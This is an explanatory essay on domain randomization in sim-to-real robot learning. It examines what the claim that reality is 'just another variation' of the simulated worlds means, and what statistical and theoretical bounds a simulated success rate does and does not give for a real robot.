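# Domain randomization and the claim that the real world lies inside the range of simulated worlds

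## What domain randomization is and what is claimed for it

Domain randomization is a way of training a robot in simulation so that what it learns also works on the physical machine. The robot practises in many simulated worlds, each with randomly chosen friction, masses, delays, lighting or colours. Training produces a policy, a program (now usually a neural network) that turns the robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. Roboticists have used the method since about 2016 on drones, arms, hands and walking robots, and they still use it routinely in papers from late 2026. The usual justification is that, with enough variety among the simulated worlds, the real world is just one more of them.

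### Why one simulator is not enough

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical score, needs far more trials than are practical on a physical robot. A robot works in real time, wears out, and can damage itself or its surroundings while it is still learning. Jakobi (1997) calculated in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that evolving a controller for a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across would have taken more than 17 months of continuous running on the robot, compared with about four hours in simulation on a workstation of the time. Simulators now run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, and they can repeat a test exactly, which is impossible on real hardware.

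Every simulator is wrong somewhere. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists many of these errors. Most simulators treat robot parts as perfectly rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points with a simple friction law, and assume that motors respond instantly. They rarely model the battery, although a drop in its voltage lowers the force a motor can deliver.

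Some of these errors are wrong parameter values, such as a friction coefficient set too low. Others come from unmodelled effects, which are real phenomena that no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces. For example, if a simulator has no parameter for the play between gear teeth, no choice of mass and friction will produce that play. This distinction matters a good deal for what randomization can do.

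Training makes both kinds of error worse, because an algorithm that searches for high scores will find actions that score well only in the flawed simulator. Even without this, a small error can stop a robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, gives the example of underestimated friction, which can leave the policy sending motor commands too weak to get the robot moving.

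Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, contrast randomization with three older ways to close the gap between simulation and reality. These are building a better simulator, with finer physics and more realistic images; system identification, which means measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match; and adaptation, which means continuing to train on data from the physical robot. Domain randomization in its pure form keeps the simulator crude, varies its parameters widely, and trains on no real data.

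People combine domain randomization with system identification. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends using system identification to narrow the uncertainty and then randomizing over what remains.

### How the method works

The designer first picks which simulator parameters to vary, then gives each one a range and a probability distribution over that range. Together these make up the randomization distribution. *GOTT* (2026), a project on robot hands that handle objects, publishes a typical set, with every value drawn uniformly:

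| Simulator parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Object size | 0.96 to 1.04 times nominal |
| Object mass | 0.5 to 3 times nominal |
| Object friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Friction coefficient of the robot's links | 0.5 to 2 |
| Motor stiffness | 0.5 to 2 times nominal |
| Motor damping | 0.3 to 3 times nominal |

The simulation also applies random forces of up to two newtons to the object. The nominal motor values come from system identification on each physical hand, so this is one of the cases that combine system identification with randomization.

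Training then runs in a loop. At the start of an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to success, failure or time limit) the computer draws a value for every parameter. The simulator with all its parameters fixed at those values is one simulated world, or domain. The policy acts in it and gets a score, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, and the next episode brings a new world. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the average score over the distribution, which Muratore and colleagues write, in slightly different symbols, as

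J(π) = E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where π is the policy, ξ the list of simulator parameters, p the randomization distribution and J(π, ξ) the expected score of π in the world with parameters ξ. The average is a design choice with consequences. It lets a policy do badly in a few worlds if that buys a better score in the many others.

The policy's input does not identify which simulated world it is in. The policy can learn one cautious way of acting that works tolerably in all of them, or it can adapt during the episode. A policy with memory can use the history of the episode to adapt, for example by pushing an object more gently after it slides further than expected.

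Designers most commonly redraw the parameters once per episode, although Muratore and colleagues remark that this has no rigorous theoretical justification. They argue against redrawing at every time step on practical grounds. In a simulated stack, cubes that changed size at every step would overlap or float apart, and the simulator would have to add movements to repair the stack. Random forces don't cause this problem, and designers often apply them during an episode. *Ada-BFM* (2026), a humanoid-robot project, draws friction and the torso's centre of mass once at the start and then knocks the robot off balance at intervals.

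The envelope is the set of simulated worlds that the randomization distribution can produce. The chosen ranges determine its limits, which are sometimes easy to miss. *GOTT* gives objects a nominal density of 200 kilograms per cubic metre and multiplies the mass by at most three, so no simulated object is denser than 600 kilograms per cubic metre. A full water bottle, at around 1,000, lies outside the envelope, though the hand may still be able to lift it.

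### Where the idea came from

Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to the Monte Carlo methods of the 1940s, contrary to the common belief that it arrived with deep learning. Its clearest ancestor in robotics is Jakobi's 1997 paper. Jakobi, then a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, evolved small neural networks by repeatedly scoring a population of controllers, keeping the better ones, and mutating and recombining them. In one task, a wheeled robot drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a lamp on one side, and must turn towards that side at the junction.

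Jakobi divided the contents of the simulator in two. The "base set" was what a controller needed and could safely rely on: how the robot moves when its motors turn, how its infrared sensors respond to a plain corridor wall, and how its light sensors respond to a lamp. The "implementation aspects" were everything else the program needed to run. There were many of these because the program did not model the maze's T-junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of one corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another, so it had a solid wall behind it where a real maze has an opening.

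Jakobi varied the base set slightly from trial to trial. A small random offset to the wheel speeds made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, and the distances at which the infrared sensors began to respond and at which they saturated also shifted a little. Jakobi reasoned that a controller that coped with this variation would also cope with the simulator's errors in modeling the real robot.

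The simulation varied the implementation aspects much more. Near the false wall behind the robot, the sensors returned maximum values in some trials, low values in others, and random numbers in still others. The corridors were 13 to 23 centimetres wide, the first was 40 to 60 centimetres long, and the robot started up to 22.5 degrees off the straight line. A controller that relied on any of these features would do well in some trials and badly in others, so evolution would discard it.

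Jakobi insisted on variation between trials because controllers can evolve to rely on noise whose character stays constant. In earlier experiments by the same group, some evolved controllers depended on the simulator's extra noise and failed on the real robot.

The radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis is that controllers that stay reliable under these conditions will transfer to reality, and that for simulators built this way "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are". Jakobi also recognized that with too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

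This resembles the modern slogan, but Jakobi wanted variation wide enough to cover the simulator's errors only for the base set. He wanted the controller to ignore all other features, so it makes no difference whether their real values fall inside the range. *Running Across the Reality Gap*, a companion paper on an eight-legged robot, goes further. Its simulator models the dynamics correctly only for proper walking. Its results for colliding legs or a dragging belly could be nonsense, because a controller that walks properly never gets into those situations.

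Later work trained controllers on ensembles of physics models, which are sets of simulators with different parameters. Tobin and colleagues credit Mordatch and collaborators with showing that this makes a controller more robust to modelling error, and describe a related project in which a robot learned to pivot a tool in its gripper under random friction and delays. Ensemble methods usually fixed their models at the outset, whereas domain randomization draws new ones at every episode. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) cites the ability to draw and run these models in parallel as a key reason for domain randomization's success.

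Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, applied the idea to vision. To teach a drone to fly down corridors using one ordinary camera, they trained it on rendered hallways that looked nothing like photographs, with random furniture, random lighting, and random wood, metal, carpet or stone textures on the walls. They reasoned that wider variation made features of real buildings more likely to appear "somewhere in the set of all possible scenes". Read strictly, this is a modest hope, because one scene could have the right lighting and another the right wall without any scene having both.

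The slogan comes from Tobin and colleagues, who wrote that, with enough variability, the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation". They trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They randomized the camera position, the lights, the number and shape of irrelevant objects, and above all the surfaces, which they covered with flat colours, gradients or checker patterns.

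The words "appear to the model" matter because a renderer limited to such patterns cannot reproduce a laboratory floor with tape and cables on it, like the floor in the real test images. The hope was that the network would respond to a real image as it did to the simulated ones, which is close to Jakobi's hope that controllers would learn what to ignore.

Peng and colleagues applied the same approach to physics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), they trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table while varying 95 simulator parameters, including the mass of each of the arm's links, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the table's height. They write that differences between simulator and reality are "modeled as variability in the source domain", meaning the simulator. If you don't know the friction, for example, you train on many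 values of it. But when the simulator doesn't model an effect at all, there is no parameter to vary, and you can only hope that varying other parameters will make up for it.

Current authors often claim less. *Ada-BFM* says the purpose is to reduce dependence on a single nominal simulation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* says domain randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the training variations, but is not guaranteed to help beyond them.

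### Three claims in one slogan

"Just another variation" can mean at least three things. One is the transfer claim, that a policy trained over varied simulators will work in reality without further training. Tobin and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis. Because it concerns an outcome, trials on a physical robot can settle it one case at a time.

The inclusion claim is that some setting of the simulator parameters reproduces the real world, and that this setting lies in the envelope. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, who were looking for a way to rank policies without running each one on a robot, state it formally as the hypothesis underlying domain randomization:

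P_DR(φ_real) > 0.

Here P_DR is the randomization distribution and φ_real denotes the real world's parameters. A continuous distribution gives any single exact value probability zero, so a second version requires P_DR to give positive probability to a region around φ_real in which no policy's performance changes much. Both versions assume that φ_real exists, and therefore that the real world is one of the simulator's possible settings, in other words that no unmodelled effect matters to the task.

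The sampling claim is that one can treat the real world as a random draw from the randomization distribution. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it explicitly, since their measure concerns transfer to "a different target domain from the same distribution". They illustrate their method with a traveller who lands at random on Mars or Venus and must set a catapult without knowing which planet it is. The sampling claim is true in this example because the landing is defined as random. It is less obvious what process would draw a real robot's workplace from the randomization distribution.

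Suppose a robot arm has to lift a mug off a kitchen counter. In training, the simulator drew the mug's friction coefficient uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 and its weight uniformly from 100 to 600 grams, and modeled the mug as a rigid body. (The numbers are invented.)

- The transfer claim holds if the arm reliably lifts the real mug. It can hold with coffee in the mug, even though the simulator has no liquids and no weight setting reproduces the sloshing, because a firm grip and a slow lift may be all the task requires. The inclusion claim is then false, and the robot works anyway.
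- Now empty the mug, and suppose that a friction of 0.55 and a weight of 350 grams reproduce it well. The inclusion claim is true. If the policy succeeds in every world of the envelope, it will lift this mug too. If it drops every mug with friction below 0.6 and lifts all the rest, it will drop this one every time.
- That same policy fails in a tenth of its simulated episodes. For a tenth to be the right forecast in the kitchen, the mugs there would need frictions spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, as if somebody had drawn them from the training distribution. This is what the sampling claim adds. If every mug in the house is glazed and damp and sits at 0.55, inclusion holds and sampling fails.

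Each claim therefore requires more of the world than the one before it. The sampling claim implies the inclusion claim, since anything drawn from the distribution lies in the envelope. The inclusion claim implies the transfer claim only for a policy that succeeds throughout the envelope, a condition that Leibovich and colleagues also state.

Muratore and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian point of view, the randomization distribution represents uncertainty about the simulator. A designer who samples friction uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 may simply be uncertain about the friction of one mug, without claiming anything about how often mugs are slippery. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but a failure rate computed from such a distribution then reflects the designer's beliefs.

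### Two quantities called the sim-to-real gap

The phrase "sim-to-real gap" causes a further confusion, because authors use it for different quantities. The sim-to-real drop is the simulated score of a policy minus the real score of the same policy. Aljalbout and colleagues call its absolute value the performance gap. The optimality gap is the real score of the best possible policy minus the real score of the trained one, and this is what theorists usually mean. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define their sim-to-real gap as

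Gap(π) = V*(real world) − V^π(real world),

where V^π is the expected total reward of the trained policy and V* that of an optimal one. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same formula. Both papers also assume that the real world is one of the simulated worlds, so the inclusion claim enters their mathematics as a premise.

Suppose the best any policy could do with a given gripper in reality is to lift a mug in 72 of 100 attempts. A policy that succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 70 of 100 real ones has a drop of 25 points from simulation to reality, but an optimality gap of only 2. A small optimality gap therefore does not justify treating a simulated score as a real one. Another policy that succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts in both settings has no drop, but its optimality gap is 32, so a small drop does not make a policy good. Aljalbout and colleagues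 write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the drop, but taken literally, an arm that never moves would meet that objective, since it lifts nothing in simulation or in reality.

In the 2019 paper, Muratore and colleagues use "optimality gap" in yet another sense, to mean how much worse the trained policy does than the best one on average over the whole randomization distribution. The definition has no separate term for the real world, so this average is the expected shortfall on the physical robot only if the sampling claim is true.

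## What a success rate over randomized simulators implies about one real world

A policy that is fixed after training will fail in some share of episodes when it is run in new simulated worlds drawn from the randomization distribution. An engineer can use elementary probability to work out whether this failure rate implies anything about the physical robot, but the answer depends on what the engineer is willing to assume about the real world.

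### What the sampling claim buys

We can assume for now that the sampling claim holds. A policy is tested for one episode in each of n independently drawn worlds and never fails. If its simulated failure rate were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 episodes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below 0.3%. The 95% describes the testing procedure, meaning that a policy with a true simulated failure rate above 0.3% would pass such a test at most one time in twenty.

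*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives an upper bound on the failure probability q for tests in which the policy sometimes fails. After k failures in n episodes, the bound is the largest q for which k or fewer failures would have probability at least δ, where 1 − δ is the chosen confidence. Ten failures in 1,000 episodes give a bound of about 1.7% at 95% confidence. The calculation uses only the successes and failures and the chosen confidence, so a hand with twenty joints needs no more test episodes than a toy cart.

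The bounds from Vincent and colleagues depend on their first assumption, that the simulator exactly represents the dynamics the robot will meet and also represents the designer's uncertainty about its parameters. They concede that this "will never exactly hold in practice". To check the bounds, they computed each one 1,000 times, each time on 100 new episodes, for simulated creatures that run, crawl or swim. They compared the results with an estimate from 10,000 episodes in the same simulator, and the bounds held at least as often as the theory guarantees. This is a good check of the statistics, but it involved no physical robot.

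The engineer must also choose the policy before drawing the test worlds, which is easy to get wrong because training rarely produces just one candidate. Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies, using 20 randomization settings with three training runs each. If all 60 were equally good and somebody tested each one and reported the lowest of the 60 bounds on the failure rate, that bound would be low partly by luck. Vincent and colleagues prove that its confidence can fall from 95% to 0.95^60, or about 5%. Requiring higher confidence from each test fixes this. With 60 candidates, it raises the bound for a policy that succeeds in all n test worlds only from about 3/n to about 7/n.

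### Failures across worlds and failures within one

Even when these conditions hold, the bound applies to worlds drawn at random, while a robot works in one particular world. Let f(ξ) be the share of episodes that the policy fails in the world with parameters ξ. The simulated failure rate is the average of f(ξ) over the randomization distribution p(ξ). A robot in one kitchen, with one set of gripper pads and one counter, has more or less one ξ, so its real failure rate is the value of f at that point, which can differ from that average.

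Suppose a test runs 10 episodes in each of 1,000 worlds, and 100 of the 10,000 episodes fail. The policy could have failed every time in 10 of the worlds and never in the other 990, or it could have a 1% chance of failing each episode in every world.

| | Patchy policy | Even policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Worlds with at least one failure, out of 1,000 | 10 | about 96 |
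| Chance that a second attempt in the same world fails, after a first failure | 100% | 1% |
| 1,000 robots, each in its own randomly drawn world, making 100 attempts each | about 10 robots fail every time and the rest never fail | a typical robot fails about once |

With the even policy, the manufacturer can program the robot to retry after a failure, and it will fail twice in a row once in 10,000 tasks. Retrying doesn't help the patchy policy. About ten customers own a robot that has never worked, while the other customers' robots work.

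A test with one episode per world cannot distinguish a policy that always fails in 1% of worlds from one that fails 1% of the time in every world, since either would fail about ten times in 1,000 episodes. Training also usually runs one episode per world, so its average score doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in certain worlds. Measuring that requires several episodes in the same world.

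Repeated episodes in one world are weaker evidence than independent episodes. If the 10,000 episodes were independent, 100 failures would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2%. For the patchy policy, they amount to 1,000 independent draws with 10 failures, and the bound is 1.7%. The difference is larger when the policy never fails. With no failures in 10,000 episodes spread over 1,000 worlds, the bound would be 0.03% if the episodes were independent. Without some reason to believe that the worlds resemble each other, it is 0.3%, because the policy could always fail in 0.3% of worlds and the sample could have missed them all.

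The last row of the table assumes that each robot's world is drawn independently. But a thousand copies of the same arm, lifting the same boxes in the same warehouse with the same brand of gripper pad, share most of their parameters. If they shared all of them, the patchy policy would have a 1% chance of failing on every arm and would otherwise fail on none, although the expected number of useless robots would still be ten.

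### Inclusion alone bounds nothing

Now drop the sampling claim and keep only the inclusion claim.

Suppose a simulator multiplies its nominal friction by a random number drawn uniformly from 0.7 to 1.3, the range that *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz et al., 2018) used for a robot hand. Suppose also that a policy always fails when the multiplier is below 0.706 and always succeeds above it. The failing interval is 0.006 wide in a range 0.6 wide, so the simulated failure rate is 1%. If the real surface has a multiplier of 0.705, the robot fails every time, even though the real world lies inside the simulated range and the simulator models everything else exactly.

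Moving the threshold closer to 0.7 can make the simulated failure rate arbitrarily small, but a real surface just below the threshold still causes failure. With a threshold of 0.7006, the simulated failure rate is 0.1%, and a test on 1,000 simulated worlds has no failures 37% of the time.

The friction example even satisfies the version of the inclusion claim that Leibovich and colleagues state for continuous distributions. The policy's performance is constant between 0.700 and 0.706, and that region has a probability of 1%. Good performance throughout the envelope would help, but a finite random test cannot establish that without an assumption about how the policy behaves between the tested worlds.

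Control theorists met the same difficulty in the 1990s. They had started using random sampling to study how a controller would behave when physical constants, such as masses and damping, could lie anywhere in a box of possible values. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, call the resulting failure probability "meaningless" unless some reasoning supports the choice of distribution. They argue that, for the same controller and the same box, the probability is zero if the distribution avoids the settings where the controller fails and one if it produces only those settings.

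Bai and colleagues recount a theorem by Barmish and Lagoa that gives some support for uniform sampling. It applies to parameters that vary independently and cluster symmetrically around the middle of their ranges. If the set of settings in which the controller works is convex and symmetric about that midpoint, no distribution in this family gives a lower probability of success than the uniform one. Uniform sampling then gives a pessimistic estimate, which is what a safety engineer wants.

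Part of this fits robot practice, since Andrychowicz and colleagues centred many of their ranges on values found by calibrating the simulator. But Bai and colleagues note that real sets of good settings generally do not have the required shape. The friction policy, for example, works from 0.706 to 1.3, which is not symmetric about 1.

### Limiting how far reality may depart from the simulator

A useful assumption lies between the sampling claim and the inclusion claim. It allows real conditions to follow a different distribution from the simulated ones, as long as they are not too concentrated in regions the simulator rarely samples.

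Let p_real(ξ) be the density of the conditions that the robot meets in use, and suppose that p_real(ξ) ≤ k·p(ξ) for every ξ, where k is a fixed number. Suppose also that the policy fails as often in each real condition as it does in the simulated world with the same parameters. Then

real failure rate = ∫ f(ξ) p_real(ξ) dξ ≤ k ∫ f(ξ) p(ξ) dξ = k × simulated failure rate.

Suppose the real surfaces have multipliers spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.76, perhaps because the factory uses a slippery coating. This range is a tenth as wide as the simulated one, so the real density there is ten times the simulated density and k = 10. Since the simulated failure rate is 1%, the real failure rate is at most 10%. The policy reaches this bound exactly, because it fails on surfaces from 0.700 to 0.706, which make up a tenth of the real ones. Without more information about the policy, no factor smaller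 than k guarantees a valid bound.

The sampling claim is the case k = 1. At the other extreme, a single unchanging surface puts all its probability on one point, so no finite k exists and there is no bound. This is why the inclusion claim gave no guarantee earlier, and it is a problem for anyone whose robot will only work at one bench.

With enough data from the real system, one can try to estimate the ratio of the two densities instead of bounding it. *Domain-Adaptive Communication-Rate Optimization for Sim-to-Real Humanoid-Robot Wireless XR Teleoperation* (2026) weights the simulated data by the estimated ratio, so that situations common in reality but rare in simulation count for more. The analysis assumes that any event with zero probability in simulation also has zero probability in reality. An unmodelled effect that matters to the task breaks that assumption, and weighting cannot make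 up for events missing from the simulated data.

Others limit the mismatch on average instead of point by point. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes choosing among trained policies by their worst-case performance over real distributions within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulated one. Its distributions describe the states that the robot passes through, but the idea carries over to worlds. The divergence is the average, over real conditions, of the logarithm of the density ratio. For the slippery factory it is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. An engineer who knows only that the divergence is at most 2.3 has to allow for a real failure rate of up to 64%, compared with 10% under the pointwise limit. The bound is looser because the average can stay moderate even if the ratio is enormous in a few conditions, and the policy could fail in those conditions.

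Vincent and colleagues compare outcomes rather than parameters. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, their bound holds after a correction that essentially adds α to it. This covers unmodelled effects, since α includes extra failures from any cause. But α is also what one would like to know, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that specifying it may be challenging. In the friction example, α is 9 percentage points for the factory with the slippery coating and 99 for the single surface at 0.705.

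Trials on the physical robot can supply the missing number. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, start by sampling real situations, meaning objects and starting positions from the conditions of interest, and then build a simulated twin of each one. They run the policy in all the twins and on the physical robot in a random subset. Their estimate of real performance is

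average simulated score over the twins + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 95% of 1,000 twins. Forty of these twins also have a real trial, and in those 40 cases the policy succeeds 38 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The correction is −20 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 95% to 75%. The confidence interval around this estimate is valid for any simulator, but a bad simulator makes it wider.

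Badithela and colleagues found that this reduced the hardware trials needed for bounds of similar width by 20 to 25%, though in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The saving is modest given that they used a state-of-the-art physics simulator and many simulated trials. They first sample situations from reality and then copy them into the simulator, so the sampling claim is true by construction, unlike when a designer picks ranges and hopes that reality falls inside them.

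### The sampled worst case

A policy with a high average success rate can still fail badly in some simulated worlds, so one might prefer to know how it does in the worst one. Computing the true worst case over a box of parameters is intractable for several standard control problems. This led to the field of probabilistic robust control, which *Research on probabilistic methods for control system design* (Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo, 2011) surveys. The field's basic result comes from *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997), which gives the number of random samples needed for a sensible substitute for the worst case.

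The procedure is to draw N worlds, run the policy in each, and note the worst performance, γ. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the theorem. If

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η)),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, the worlds in which the policy does worse than γ have a total probability of at most η. For η = 1% and 99.9% confidence the formula gives N = 688.

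The proof ranks all worlds from worst to best and marks the worst 1%. If at least one of the N draws lands in the marked set, then γ, the worst result among the draws, is at least as bad as every result outside the set, so a new draw does worse than γ with probability at most 1%. The chance that all N draws miss the marked set is 0.99^N, which drops below one in a thousand at N = 688. The argument doesn't depend on friction, robots or the number of parameters, so 688 worlds are enough for two parameters or two thousand.

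With a formula from Alamo and colleagues, an engineer can draw 2,022 worlds, accept up to five failures, and still state with 99.9% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of worlds. If no failures are allowed, checking 60 candidate policies at once, so that the statement holds for whichever one passes, requires about 1,100 worlds instead of the 688 needed for a single policy.

The remaining 1% can include complete failure, as an example from Bai and colleagues shows. Their control system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and it loses stability wherever the first parameter equals 0.01. A box centred on zero in which the system is certain to be stable must therefore extend less than 0.01 in each direction. They then draw 4,603 settings at random from the full ±0.5 box, and the system is stable in every one. This gives 99% confidence that the system is unstable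 in at most 0.1% of the full box, and they count this as enlarging the volume of the usable box by a factor of at least 6,250,000. The unstable slice still runs through the full box near its middle, but it is infinitely thin, so random draws will practically never hit it.

In this example a real system would have to be very unlucky to land on the slice. With many parameters, however, a region with 1% of the probability need not be unusual. If there are 95 independent parameters, each uniform, the worlds in which every parameter lies in the middle 95% of its range have a total probability of 0.95^95, or about 0.8%. Nothing in these worlds is extreme, and a carefully calibrated robot probably belongs among them. A typical random world has four or five parameters in the outer 5% of their ranges. So the theorem, with its 688 worlds and 99.9% confidence, is compatible with a policy that fails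 whenever all the parameters are ordinary. Nobody expects training to produce such a policy, but that expectation comes from knowledge about robots and learning, not from the theorem.

γ also need not be close to the true worst case. Bai and colleagues consider what it would take to guarantee that it is. Even if the function changes gradually with the parameters, at least one sample has to land near the worst setting. If "near" means within a box that spans a tenth of each range, then with three parameters the box holds a thousandth of the volume, and 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 samples. With ten parameters it takes about 69 billion. The theorem needs only 688 samples because it doesn't require any of them to land near the worst setting.

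A later branch of the field uses random worlds for design as well as testing. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, optimize a controller against N randomly drawn worlds and bound the share of unseen worlds in which it fails its specification. In one example, they use 5,206 random settings of an uncertain system to tune a device that cancels a disturbance. Barring a one in ten billion chance of a misleading draw, the device fails its specification in at most 1% of possible settings.

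The theorem requires a convex problem, one in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. The next section covers the results that apply to trained policies, which rest on other assumptions.

The 1% is measured using a probability over the uncertain settings. Campi and colleagues write that this probability sometimes measures how likely the settings are, and at other times "simply describes the relative importance we attribute" to them. The second description seems closer for most robot training. A designer who draws friction from 0.7 to 1.3 has decided how much weight to give each value, so the resulting guarantee covers 99% of the settings as the designer weighted them.

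### Ninety-five ranges

Having many parameters also makes the inclusion claim less likely to be true. Peng and colleagues varied 95 simulator parameters in the puck-pushing project, and the claim holds only if every real value lies within its range. If each range independently had a 99% chance of containing the real value, all 95 would do so with probability 0.99^95, or about 38%, so at least one real value would probably lie outside its range. For a 95% chance that all the ranges are right, each could have only about a 1 in 1,850 chance of being wrong.

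The 38% figure is a fair illustration, but it assumes that the ranges are right or wrong independently, which is a guess. If they were all right or wrong together, for example because they all rested on one calibration, the probability that every range contains the real value would be 99%. In the least favourable case, where no two ranges are ever wrong at once, it would be 5%.

The density bound also weakens as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the real values lie inside all 95 ranges and spread evenly over the middle 91% of each. Then k is about 1.1 for one parameter and 1.1^95, or about 8,600, for all 95 together. Even a simulated failure rate of one in 8,600 gives an uninformative bound of 100%.

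These calculations assume that all 95 parameters matter, but many of them may make no difference to a given policy. If only five affect whether the puck reaches its target, the chance that all the relevant ranges are right is 95%, and k is 1.6. OpenAI went further when it presented the project, writing that "the simulator need not match the real-world in appearance or dynamics". The hope is that the policy has learned to cope with variation in general and would therefore still work if a real value fell outside its range. The mathematics so far cannot represent this hope, because it allows the policy to behave completely differently at frictions of 0.7059 and 0.7061.

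### Policies that fail gradually

Defenders of randomization can reasonably object that real policies are not designed as counterexamples. The friction policy's failure rate changes abruptly at a multiplier of 0.706. If it instead changed by at most 10 percentage points for each change of 0.1 in the multiplier, far weaker assumptions about the real world would be enough to draw conclusions from the simulated success rate.

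Suppose the average failure rate in simulation is 1%, as before, and let h be the failure rate at the worst friction in the range. The failure rate can only fall gradually on either side of that point, so a high peak raises the average. The peak raises it least when it sits at one end of the range and the failure rate falls in a straight line to zero. The graph is then a triangle of height h and base h, with area h²/2. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.6, gives an average of h²/1.2, which equals 1% when h ≈ 11%.

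If the failure rate changes by at most 10 percentage points for each 0.1 change in the multiplier, the policy fails at most 11% of the time on any real surface with a multiplier between 0.7 and 1.3, including a single fixed surface at 0.705. If the limit is 1 percentage point per 0.1, the worst case is 3.5%. These bounds require the inclusion claim but not the sampling claim. If the 10-point limit also holds just outside the range, a surface at 0.65 fails at most 16% of the time, although the simulator never produced it.

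There is reason to expect many policies to behave like this. Sensor noise, random pushes and varied starting positions turn a sharp threshold into a gradual one, because the same friction is sometimes enough and sometimes not. Memory can flatten the curve further, because a policy that detects slipping and tightens its grip has no fixed friction at which it suddenly fails.

Contact can make failure change abruptly. A gripper that always squeezes with the same force holds an object when friction is above a certain value and drops it when friction is below, which produces the cliff at 0.706. Assuming gradual change also gives a weaker guarantee as the number of relevant parameters grows. Suppose there are two parameters like the friction multiplier, each with the same limit on how much the failure rate can change across its range, and their effects at most add up. A 1% simulated failure rate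 then allows a worst-case failure rate of 28%, and with three such parameters it allows 48%.

An engineer can test gradual change in the simulator, unlike the sampling claim. To do so, the engineer fixes the friction at 0.70, lets everything else vary, runs 1,000 episodes, and repeats this at 0.71, 0.72 and so on up to 1.30. The cliff policy would fail all 1,000 episodes at the first setting, even though its average success rate over random worlds is 99%.

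A modern simulator can easily run a sweep of this kind for each of 95 parameters. Failures that occur only when two parameters are unfavourable at once are harder to find, because there are 4,465 pairs. An unmodelled effect has no parameter to sweep. If the simulator omits play in the gears, a success rate that changes gradually with friction does not show how the policy responds to that play.

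## Theorems on policies trained with domain randomization

The bounds in the previous section apply to any policy. Several theorems also use the fact that domain randomization trains for the highest average score, and so bound how badly the trained policy can do in reality. Most assume that the real world lies inside the range of simulated worlds, and most bound the optimality gap.

### Why the bound grows with the number of worlds

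Chen and colleagues represent the simulator as a set of worlds that share states, actions and rewards but have different dynamics. Training draws worlds from this set with equal probability, and the policy can use memory. They also assume that training returns the policy with the highest average score over the set.

Much of the analysis rests on a short argument, Lemma 1. A policy's loss in a world is the best score any policy could get there minus the score this policy gets. Suppose there are M worlds, and some reference policy, not necessarily the trained one, has a loss of at most C in each.

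1. The reference policy's average loss over the M worlds is at most C.
2. The trained policy has the highest average score of all policies, so its average loss is also at most C.
3. The trained policy's losses in the M worlds therefore add up to at most M × C. Since no loss can be negative, no single loss exceeds this total.

The real world is one of the M, so

optimality gap ≤ M × C.

If scores range from 0 to 1 and C = 0.02, the bound is 0.2 for ten worlds and 2 for a hundred. A bound of 2 is useless because no policy can lose more than 1.

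The factor M arises because training minimises the average loss over the simulated worlds. With a hundred worlds, the trained policy could fail completely in two and be perfect in the other 98, and the real world could be one of the two. An algorithm that minimised the largest loss over the set would avoid this. Its worst loss could not exceed the reference policy's, so its loss would be at most 0.02 in every world. Minimising the largest loss is usually much harder, which helps explain why roboticists train on the average.

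If training is imperfect but the policy's average score is within η of the highest possible, the bound becomes M × (C + η). With ten worlds, an η of 0.01 raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.3. Nobody knows the highest possible average for a real training problem, so η is also unknown.

These bounds do not include the simulated success rate, so an engineer who measures 99% success in simulation cannot use that number in them. For failure rates, the third step of the argument gives the density-ratio bound from the previous section, with k = M.

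### Recovering from mistakes and remembering them

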